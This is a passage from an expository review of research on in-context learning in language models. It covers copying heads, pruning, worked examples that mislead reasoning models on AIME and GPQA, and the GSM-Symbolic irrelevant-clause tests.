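A patching test shows that the query still affects Pythia's output. Yang and colleagues ran a second prompt that asked for the other value, such as "one" instead of "many", and copied the model's activations for that word into the original run after an early layer. They checked whether the model wrote the full form that the new value called for. The Pythia models did so 59% to 69% of the time when the prompt already showed that combination on another word. When it didn't, they did so at most 8% of the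 time, compared with 26% for OLMo-2-7B and 91% for Qwen3-8B.

So the Pythia models can use the query to pick out a combination that the prompt contains, but they can rarely build a new one. Sometimes they got the requested ending right but not the rest of the word. When Yang and colleagues counted only the ending, one Pythia model's success on new combinations rose to 31%.

### The change comes in stages during training

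Ai2, the institute that makes the OLMo models, publishes *checkpoints*, which are versions of the models saved throughout training. Yang and colleagues used them to date each step in OLMo-2-7B's progress on the task. They got most of the dates by fitting curves to the checkpoints' scores.

| What the model does | Training tokens so far |
|---|---|
| Begins its answer with the right made-up word | 11 billion |
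| Gets the first ending right when asked for it alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt already shows | 224 billion |
| Gets the second ending right when asked for it alone | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested value than on the closest example (D turns negative) | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the right new combination first more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the right new combination on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

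By about 630 billion tokens of training, the query had more control over the answer than the closest example did, but the model was still doing worse than chance. Accuracy alone showed no progress until the model had trained on more than twice as many tokens. Even the finished model writes the right form on only 30% of prompts.

The order varies between runs. Of the 17 training runs Yang and colleagues followed, seven ended with accuracy above chance. In those seven, D first turned negative at or before the checkpoint where accuracy passed chance, but in an older OLMo run it then hovered around zero until after accuracy had risen. In the other ten, D never stayed negative. When they trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy passed 90% within 50 steps, and D turned negative at about the same time as accuracy rose. The long delay therefore seems to come from learning on general text,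 which rarely rewards this skill.

Copying also comes first in a simpler task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia-160M usually ranks the repeated name higher and gets only 32% right. At that stage, some heads already copy the repeated name, but the head that will later suppress it gives it less than 1% of its attention.

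### Why silencing the copying heads isn't enough

Weakening the copying helps in the Mary and John task. Both names are in the prompt, so lowering the score of the wrong one leaves the other as the obvious choice. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the copying heads' outputs with average values, the preference moved towards the right name in all four early models they tested. Pasting the weights of the fully trained suppressing head into three early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

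Yang and colleagues tried something similar with the made-up words. For each model, they calculated how much each head directly adds to the copied answer's score, then silenced the five that added the most. This raised m by 0.7 to 2.0 nats in Pythia-1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and several OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, but the preference for the copy remained. Blocking the example's ending had a much larger effect, raising m by more than 5 nats in Pythia-1.4B.

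They also disabled the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts. When given the start of the word, the model then chose the right last ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. When it had to write the whole form, it succeeded on only 11% of prompts, up from 5%. Its success rate at writing combinations that the prompt did show fell from 81% to 56%.

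In a third attempt, Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M on a further billion tokens, penalizing ten copying heads for attending to the closest example's ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about 0.3 to under 0.01, but P(copy) was still about 0.56 after training, and the model never wrote the right form.

Making *wug-or-um* less likely doesn't make a model write *wug-or-nak*. To write *wug-or-nak*, it has to join two endings that never appear together in the prompt, and these models hadn't learned to do that. When they don't copy, they can still write one of the other combinations or stop after one ending.

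Copying also involves more than a few heads, so silencing those few would not stop it entirely. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed a model's heads one by one, starting with those that copied least. Copying ability fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly every head contributes a little. Models seem to copy in two ways. According to work summarised in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), some heads copy exact tokens and others copy whole words as concepts, for tasks such as translation.

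### Training that taught the missing step

A partly trained SmolLM2-1.7B did produce the right form after further training that included similar problems. Yang and colleagues continued its training for a billion tokens on ordinary text, replacing 3% of the text with synthetic documents. Each document defined some endings, asked for combinations of them and gave the answers. The documents used different made-up words and endings from those in the test.

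| After a billion more tokens | P(copy) | Writes the right form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| With 3% synthetic documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Most of the change came early. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them synthetic, the model already wrote the right form on 56% of prompts. Yang and colleagues also tried real passages that define a term and use it later, but the model kept copying.

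Like the test, the synthetic documents asked for combinations they hadn't shown, but a control on SmolLM2-360M suggests that this isn't why they worked. In the control version, every requested combination also appeared on another made-up word. Two runs with this version ended at 65% and 77% right, compared with 71% and 84% for two runs with unshown combinations. Both versions give the model practice at using definitions from the prompt to answer a question.

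### Pruning neurons instead of heads

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) improved a model's results by switching off some of its *neurons*, which are single units in the parts of a layer outside attention. They counted a wrong answer as copied if it matched the answer to any example in the prompt.

They found the neurons with a vowel-counting task. A prompt might give 2 for New York and 1 for Lyon, then ask about Florida. The right answer is 3, and a model that answers 1 or 2 has made a copying error. For prompts with such errors, they calculated the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the answers in the prompt. They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to the gap by raising its value w from zero to its normal value in 20 steps:

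contribution ≈ (normal value of w / 20) × sum, over the 20 steps, of the slope of |gap| with respect to w

A large slope means a small change in the neuron changes the gap a lot. Ali and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero, trying between 1% and 10% of them and keeping the setting that gave the best vowel counts. They then tested the model on other tasks with the same neurons switched off. The table compares this with switching off the same number of random neurons, with one example in the prompt.

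| Model | Task | Unchanged | Copying neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | capital letters | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT2-Small | capital letters | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| Bloom-560M | capital letters | 76% | 81% | 76% |
| OPT-350M | opposites | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT2-Small | opposites | 6% | 19% | 8% |
| Bloom-560M | opposites | 57% | 61% | 57% |

The gains depend mostly on pruning the chosen neurons, though pruning random ones produced about a third of GPT2-Small's gain on capital letters. The gains tend to shrink with more examples in the prompt. With three or four, GPT2-Small got every capital letter right with or without pruning.

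That last result may explain why pruning worked here when silencing heads failed on the made-up words. GPT2-Small could already capitalize a letter but often didn't when given one example, so weakening the copying let it use that ability. The Pythia models had almost no ability to combine two endings, so weakening their copying could do little to help. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by pruning neurons on the made-up-word task.

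### Fine-tuning on mixed contexts

Malu and colleagues changed the training prompts but did not alter the model's components directly. Besides the copying described earlier, they measured how accuracy depends on the similarity between the examples and the query. They fine-tuned on 50,000 sentence pairs per language, with up to five examples in each prompt, and tested 32 combinations of model, target language and test set. They also tested the models on database queries and on turning requests into formal commands.

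When the prompt contained very close examples, a model trained with random examples did worse than one fine-tuned with no examples. A model trained only with similar examples did poorly on queries that had no close match. A model trained with a mixture of random and similar examples, including paraphrases of some queries, was among the best at every level of similarity.

Malu and colleagues also tested for copying that ignores the inputs. They put a paraphrase of the query among random examples and shuffled the outputs so that every input had the wrong one. A model that matches inputs should give the output now paired with the paraphrase, but a model that ignores them might copy any of the other outputs, so they scored how closely the model's answer overlapped with one of those others. During training, the score fell for random and mixed prompts but stayed higher for prompts with only similar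 examples.

A Qwen model trained only with similar examples made a mistake in Lithuanian like the earlier one in Tamil. Asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials, it returned the translation from an example about the lactose in a tablet.

The paraphrases alone don't explain the benefit of mixing. When Malu and colleagues added paraphrases of all the training queries to the store and always retrieved the nearest examples, accuracy dropped sharply on queries without a close match. Every training prompt then contained a near-copy of its query, so training did little to push the model to learn the task itself. But the mixture may be more complicated than necessary, since leaving out the prompts that put one similar example among random ones made no difference in a comparison without paraphrases.

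### From made-up words to ordinary tasks

Some of the results depend on the made-up words used in the experiments. When short codes replaced the endings, Pythia-2.8B's P(copy) fell from 0.73 to 0.38, so the rule's answer became more likely than the copied one, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. OLMo-2-7B's shift in control and its rise in accuracy came at about the same time in that version, so the long gap between them may be specific to the endings.

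Yang and colleagues also tested the models on a real language, Southern Quechua, which adds endings to nouns for the possessor and the case, much like the made-up language. With hyphens between the endings, the Pythia models again preferred the copy, while the larger Qwen models preferred the form that follows the rule. In normal spelling, where *tanta-y-pi* becomes *tantaypi*, eight of ten models ranked the right form first on at most 10% of prompts, and Qwen3-8B did so on 42%. The end of the noun and the first ending often share a token in normal spelling, which seems to make the rule much harder to apply.

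Gains from training don't carry over well either. Yang and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the synthetic documents, and afterward all five scored at least 91% on the made-up words. None improved reliably on other tests of combining rules, and OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 points on one of them.

Short exercises that another model wrote from real documents worked better. Each exercise defines a label or a rule and asks a question about it. After fine-tuning on them, SmolLM2-1.7B scored 17.6 points higher at sorting questions by type when the prompt replaced the category names with made-up symbols, even though the exercises contained neither those questions nor their labels. The exercises didn't help on the made-up-word task, where the model copied as much as before.

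The largest model in any of these experiments has 40 billion weights, and the leading models of 2026 are closed to this kind of inspection. The made-up-word test also limited answers to eight tokens. Pythia had trouble joining the endings in a single step. Given more tokens, a reasoning model could split that into three easy steps by writing down that "big" adds -or, then that "many" adds -nak, and then joining the two.

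## Why can a correct solution to a similar problem mislead?

Giving a reasoning model a correct solution to a similar problem can lower its accuracy. This is surprising because the model writes out its steps before it answers, so it should be able to note how the example works, check whether the method suits the query, and adapt it.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) took examples with full reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 from OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of 114,000 questions about maths, science, code and puzzles. For each query, they used an embedding search to find the closest questions and put them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

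The queries came from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All five models did worse on both with examples than without them.

| Benchmark | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

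AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. With one example, the models solve about two to five fewer problems, and the largest drop with three examples is ten or eleven. Any one model could drop by two problems by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when every model loses accuracy on both benchmarks and loses more as examples are added, although all the models were tested on the same 30 problems.

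Wang and colleagues describe the retrieved problems as closely matched to the queries, but they don't report any similarity scores. Even the nearest stored problem can be quite different from a competition problem. They also didn't test random examples, so their results show that these examples did harm, but not that similarity caused it.

### Eight digits and sixteen chairs

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to two kinds of mistake. In one, the model treats the query as if it were the same problem as the example. In their illustration, the query asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also uses the digits 1 to 8, but it is about making two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its reasoning splits the digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The model did the same with the query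 and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

Wang and colleagues present this as the error, but the two sums really are 18:

1. A number is divisible by 22 if it is even and divisible by 11.
2. It is divisible by 11 if the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions differ by a multiple of 11 (or not at all).
3. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36. Two whole numbers that add up to 36 differ by an even number, so the difference has to be 0, 22 or more.
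4. The largest difference possible is (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) − (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 16. So the difference is 0, and both sums are 18.
5. There are 8 ways to choose four digits with a sum of 18 for the odd positions. Each choice allows 4! × 4! = 576 orders, which makes 4,608 numbers.
6. Half of these end in an even digit, so the answer is 2,304.

The step the model borrowed happened to be right, but the model missed that the last digit must be even, as Wang and colleagues also point out. A model that stopped at step 5 would count twice as many numbers as it should. The example doesn't require an even number, so following it closely could have led the model to overlook that condition, though the model might have overlooked it without the example too.

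The rule about 18 isn't even a good way to solve the example. The smallest difference is 5,123 − 4,876 = 247, and the digits of those numbers sum to 11 and 25. Reasoning models try ideas and drop some of them, so a long solution can reach the right answer and still contain steps that aren't worth copying.

The other kind of mistake is failing to apply a method that does fit. In this query, eight people each choose a different chair from a row of 16, and nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. The task is to count the possible sets of occupied chairs. The example lists every pair of adjacent positions, A–B, B–C and so on, to turn its own rule into a list of forbidden pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, the model should have listed the adjacent chairs in the same way and worked out that the query forbids three occupied chairs in a row. Instead, the model treated any two occupied chairs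 in a row as forbidden.

The eight empty chairs create nine gaps, counting the ends of the row. If no two people may sit together, each gap holds at most one person, and there are 9 ways to fill eight of the nine gaps. If two may sit together but not three, each gap holds up to two people, and there are 2,907 ways to distribute the eight people among the gaps.

This case isn't clearly different from the one with the digits. Forbidding adjacent pairs was the example's rule, so the model may simply have copied it. A physics case is a better illustration of a method that fits but goes wrong in use. The example finds how far an unstable particle travels before it decays:

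τ = ħ/Γ  (lifetime of the particle at rest)

τ_lab = γτ  (longer lifetime seen in the laboratory, because the particle is moving fast)

d = βcτ_lab  (distance travelled)

The query needed exactly these steps. The model skipped the middle one and used τ instead of τ_lab, so its distance was too short by a factor of γ.

Wang and colleagues' cases show ways a correct example can mislead, but they can't explain a drop of 16 or 35 points because the paper doesn't count how many of the lost problems involved either mistake.

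### Random examples can also lower scores

Correct examples can do harm even when they aren't similar to the query. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three older models on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They used up to 16 randomly chosen examples, with solutions either taken from the dataset or written by the model itself. The table shows each model's best score with each kind of solution. It includes model-written solutions only if the model wrote them without a prompt to reason step by step.

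| Model | No examples | Dataset solutions | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 74.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, lost nearly 10 points when its examples were the dataset's solutions and almost nothing when they were its own. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that a model has to adapt to the style and format of someone else's solutions, which distracts it from the problem. Llama gained from examples of either kind, but it did slightly better, at 81.4%, with no examples and the words "Let's think step by step". Prompting it to reason seems to have helped more than showing it worked solutions. A model's own solutions made better examples if it had written them after being given those same words. With these examples, the best scores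 were 85.5% for Mathstral, 91.6% for Qwen and 84.4% for Llama.

Part of a drop like this can come from how the answers are marked. With one dataset example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when the marking program searched for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state its final answer.

In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional wording in maths problems, average accuracy on GSM8K was 80.9% with no examples and 74.9% with eight simple ones.

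Part of the loss that Wang and colleagues found might have appeared with any examples. An unfamiliar style is a less likely cause, at least for the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, because the examples were in the style they had learned. Length could matter more. An average example for an AIME query had about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and 750 of answer, so three examples took up nearly 21,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues allowed a maximum of 32,000. If that limit included the prompt, a model with three examples had only about 11,000 tokens left for its own work, compared with nearly 32,000 for a model with none. Some of the 35-point drop could then come from models running out of tokens.

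### Solving the query without the example's solution

Wang and colleagues describe a reasoning model's answer as the product of two stages. With C for the examples, x for the query, z for the model's reasoning and y for its answer,

P(z, y | C, x) = P(z | C, x) × P(y | C, x, z)

The examples can interfere with either the reasoning or the answer. A simple fix is to let the model reason with the example in the prompt, then remove the example and have the model answer from the query and its own reasoning. This changes the second factor to P(y | x, z). Scores were higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but lower than with no example, probably because the example had already made the reasoning worse.

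Their full remedy, which they call Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution out of the reasoning stage too:

1. The model compares the two questions, without trying to solve the query.
2. It reads the example's solution and picks out ideas that could carry over.
3. It solves the query with the comparison and these ideas in the prompt, but not the example's solution.

For the digit problem, a good comparison would note that both problems arrange the digits 1 to 8 but only the query has a divisibility condition. The model can still see part of the example in step 3, because the printed prompt for that step includes the example's question.

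With this procedure, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%, or about four more problems out of 30. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 percentage points, which is less than one problem. An extended version also has the model criticise and revise its reasoning in several rounds.

All of this takes more computation than answering once, and extra computation can raise accuracy without any example. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the procedure with majority voting, in which a model solves the problem several times and gives its most common answer. These are the scores on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs:

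| Method | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no example | 42.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Vote of 3 attempts, no example | 46.7% | 51.3% | 39.3% |
| Insight-to-Solve | 48.0% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| Insight-to-Solve with revision | 51.3% | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| Vote of 32 attempts, no example | 52.0% | 62.0% | 44.7% |

Insight-to-Solve beats a vote of three by less than one problem for every model. On GPQA Diamond, the gap is 0.2 points or less. The version with revision does slightly worse than a vote of 32 on AIME, but beats it on GPQA Diamond for two of the three models. Wang and colleagues consider that version and the vote of 32 roughly comparable in compute.

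The procedure seems to prevent the harm, since it raised scores while pasting in a whole solution lowered them. It is much less clear whether the example adds anything. Wang and colleagues don't report running the same three steps with a random example, which would test this. They also don't compare GPT-4.1 with majority voting, so its 14-point gain could come largely from the additional steps. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so it may have had more to gain from them.

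### When the farthest examples beat the nearest

Chung and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier pair of triangle problems, did compare similar examples with others. For each query, they ranked the stored questions by similarity and made one prompt from the most similar and another from the least similar. They also used a set of examples chosen without regard to the query. They tested five models, including two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

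On BANKING77, where the task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the nearest examples were consistently better than the farthest. On geometry problems, number theory problems and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, the nearest examples were consistently worse than the farthest or unselected ones, for reasoning models as well as the others. Chung and colleagues show these gaps only in charts and don't include a score with no examples, so their results don't show whether the models would have done better with none.

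Two similar messages to a bank usually belong in the same category, so a model can often reuse the label of one for the other. But Chung and colleagues argue that with geometry problems, a prompt full of similar questions can give the model solutions that conflict with what is required to solve the query.

The order of the examples may also have contributed. In the prompts with similar examples, the nearest one came first, which in the longest prompts put more than a hundred other solutions between it and the query. Chung and colleagues found that order matters a lot in reasoning tasks. They embedded each complete example, with its solution, and treated the examples in a prompt as points along a path. With e₁, e₂, … for the embeddings in order, the turn at example i is

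θᵢ = angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

Accuracy tended to be higher when the turns were gentler, with a correlation of −0.55 between sharpness and accuracy. With the same 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when they were ordered to give gentle turns and 72.7% when they were ordered to give sharp ones. Since order alone can make a difference of nearly 8 points, a fair test of similarity would try each set of examples in several orders.

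In the tests by Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara, the nearest examples worked better than random ones on both sets of maths word problems. Simple word problems often share a template, so a question with similar wording is more likely to need the same calculation. That would explain the difference from geometry, though nobody seems to have measured how often the nearest problem in each of these datasets uses the right method.

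Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?*, found a comparable split between types of question. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 gained more from examples that were more similar to the query. On open questions in physics and computer science, it did best with no added text and worst with the most relevant text. The open-question result comes from 160 answers, each marked by the same six people, whose raw scores varied a good deal. The added text was also often background information rather than a solved problem. For a question about an electron's speed, the relevant text gave the formula λ = h/(mv) and the electron's mass, which are what one needs to solve it. Such text seems unlikely to mislead a model in the way a wrong method can.

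### Do reasoning models benefit from examples?

Chung and colleagues also report results that seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues. With unselected examples, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128. The scores in between, and those for GPT-5.2, make the pattern less simple:

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
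| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-14B's gain on geometry came entirely from the last step, while GPT-5.2 gained nothing there. On DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 improved steadily and Qwen3-14B got slightly worse.

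The two studies can both be right because they use different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared one to three examples with none, while Chung and colleagues compared 128 examples with 16. Chung and colleagues report scores of about 66% with 16 examples and 73% with 128, but they don't give a zero-shot score. If that score were 75%, for instance, the drop to 66% with 16 examples and the recovery to 73% with 128 would be consistent with both studies.

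The examples also differed. Wang and colleagues used the nearest problems, with long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The gains in the table come from unselected problems with the much shorter solutions supplied with the datasets. For 128 of these examples to fit within Qwen3's limit of 131,000 tokens, each could average at most about 1,000 tokens, compared with nearly 7,000 for an AIME example. AIME problems are also much harder than most of the geometry problems.

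Qwen3 may not have been learning methods from the 128 solutions. To test this, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced every solution with a copy of the first one, so nearly every example showed the working for a different problem.

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | correct ones | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | first one repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% |
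| Qwen3-14B | correct ones | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | first one repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% |

They take the lower scores with 128 repeated solutions as evidence that the models use the methods in the examples. But the models also improved when the added solutions didn't match their questions. Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points from the additional correct examples and 8.1 from the additional mismatched ones. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 6.9 and 3.6 points. So most of the smaller model's gain, and about half of the larger one's, didn't depend on the solutions fitting their questions. It might have come from seeing more questions and answers, or from the longer prompt.

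Reasoning seems to help a model use a long prompt. Given 128 geometry examples, Qwen3-14B scored 73.1% with its reasoning mode on and 65.8% with it off. It also wrote about 24% less reasoning with 128 examples than with 16, which may mean that the extra examples reduced how much reasoning it needed.

The source of the solutions matters here, as it did for Mathstral. On number theory, Qwen3-14B scored higher with its own solutions than with the dataset's at every prompt length, for example 94.4% compared with 91.2% at 128 examples. These scores are averages over five random orders. Qwen3-8B gained less from its own solutions, and almost nothing at 16 examples.

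There is less evidence about stronger models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would get better results. Adding the same three solved examples to every query changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at the low reasoning setting, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high. These changes are too small to show help or harm, and the examples weren't chosen for similarity.

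Wen and colleagues come closer to the question by comparing expert-chosen problems with retrieved ones. GPT-5 benefited only from the expert-chosen ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gained up to 12%, or about four of the 35 test problems, from a related problem. That is similar to GPT-4.1's gain on AIME. Nobody seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on the same queries with no example, a random one and a similar one. That test is needed to tell whether similar solutions still mislead them.

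### Choosing examples by method

The expert-chosen problems in that test shared a structure with the query, meaning that they shared an idea or a strategy of proof without being equivalent to it. Wen and colleagues distinguish this from equivalence, where only the notation or presentation differs, and from merely belonging to the same area, such as number theory, where problems may need quite different methods. They conclude that a retrieved problem helps only if its structure fits the query.

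Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, separated method from topic more carefully, although they fine-tuned models instead of putting examples in the prompt. They generated 2,000 probability and combinatorics problems with two methods of solution. The methods were finding a quantity that stays the same when other things change and counting the same collection in two ways.

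This gave them four groups of problems. They trained a model on 450 solutions from one group and tested it on another group that shared only the method or only the topic. To test on probability problems solved by counting in two ways, for example, they compared a model trained on combinatorics problems solved the same way with one trained on probability problems solved by the other method. They tested on each group in turn so that one group with unusually good solutions couldn't decide the overall result.

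Training on the same method gave higher accuracy than training on the same topic in all 20 combinations of model and test group. The average advantage was 10.8 points, and it was 14.3 points when the topics were number theory and geometry and the methods were two others. For Qwen3-4B-Base, training on the same topic with a different method lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points in the main experiment, compared with no training. Training on the same method with a different topic raised it by 9.9 points.

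A search by similarity would have picked the problems that shared a topic with the test problem, which were less useful than those that shared a method. In the experiment with number theory and geometry, the average similarity between a test problem and its nearest training problem was 0.727 when they shared the topic and 0.544 when they shared the method. Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of solutions may work differently from showing it a few in a prompt, but Goudarzi and colleagues cite evidence that method matters in prompts too. In 2024, Didolkar and colleagues found that maths examples requiring the same skill as the query worked better in prompts than examples on the same topic.

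Psychologists had found a similar gap between topic and method in people. In a 1981 study that Goudarzi and colleagues describe, Chi and colleagues had people sort physics problems. Experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy, while novices grouped them by topic, such as objects on slopes.

People also have trouble using an example whose method does fit. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes experiments in which people read a military story containing the idea they needed for a later problem. In one experiment, 35% to 43% solved the problem without a hint. In a 1991 study by Novick and Holyoak, people saw a problem solved using the least common multiple, the smallest number that several others divide into. Few then managed to use the same method on problems about arranging the members of a band and packing cookies, even with explicit hints about which numbers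 in the two problems corresponded.

These people mostly failed to use a good example, so their error is closer to the skipped step in the particle problem than to the borrowed rule about 18. Kilov argues that recognising a shared structure takes knowledge of the subject and practice. The hints in the 1991 study helped people recognise the structure, but most still couldn't apply the method to the new problem. Better retrieval may have the same limit for language models, because a model given an example with the right method still has to adapt that method to the query.

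## Why does a method shown in the prompt fail on a slightly changed problem?

A model can have the right method in its prompt and still fail on a problem that differs from the example in only one respect. Researchers have produced this failure by adding a clause to the question, making the task larger, and asking the model to combine parts that the examples show only separately. Their best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024. Some of the failures have since disappeared, and others may not have the cause the researchers proposed.

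### An irrelevant clause

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) raised this question in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a second set, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. The prompt contained eight standard GSM8K examples about other questions.

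| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

They then replaced the standard examples with eight solved versions of the same question. For Oliver's kiwis, that means eight problems with different numbers, each solved by adding Friday, Saturday and twice Friday, and none with a remark about size. Yet in their main comparison, which included Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, accuracy stayed within the standard deviation of the earlier scores (about 4 to 5 points), so a model that had failed on four out of five questions still failed on roughly that many.

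Some weaker models did much better with these examples, which Mirzadeh and colleagues call notable but don't explain. One possible explanation is that copying gives the right answer here, because a model that repeats the examples' steps with the new numbers never uses the five small kiwis. The stronger models went wrong by departing from the examples to use the new clause, which is the opposite of the copying errors described earlier.

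Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the eight versions to show that the clause is irrelevant. But the examples only show how to solve the question without such a clause. After seeing the same problem eight times, a reader might well think that an extra remark in the ninth version matters to the answer. A better demonstration would include irrelevant clauses in the questions and leave them out of the solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried this, using eight examples from other questions, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

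### Is the clause really irrelevant?

In another of their questions, a sourdough loaf costs $9 and a muffin costs $3. The model has to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39. Many people would probably do the same, since the question seems to make the donation a condition.

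*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that most of the drop comes from added clauses that weren't truly irrelevant. The paper reran the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the standard eight examples. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. With all of these clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. With those 117, no model lost more than 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

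One clause that passed the check is about a discount on 50 or more anchors, when the customer is buying fewer. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change the total.

The improvement must come mainly from the choice of clauses rather than from newer models, because GPT-4o, in the version that was current when the original study came out, recovered too. Having a model select the clauses is also somewhat circular, because if GPT-5.5 classifies a clause as irrelevant, other models can probably identify it as irrelevant too. When Opus did the checking, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the losses were still not significant.

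In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), people made the final choice of clauses. A model proposed three for each template, and the researchers picked one that was plausible but didn't affect the reference answer. They also made control versions with a neutral clause of similar length, either with the same number as the distracting clause or with no number. These are accuracies with step-by-step reasoning and no in-context examples:

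| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, same number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Distracting | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra length barely lowered scores. A harmless description containing a number lowered them by 5 to 8 points, a drop that is hard to attribute to ambiguity. A clause that suggests a calculation lowered them by 17 to 30 points, but some of these clauses may be ambiguous, because a reader can have some reason to use a clause even if adding it leaves the reference answer unchanged.

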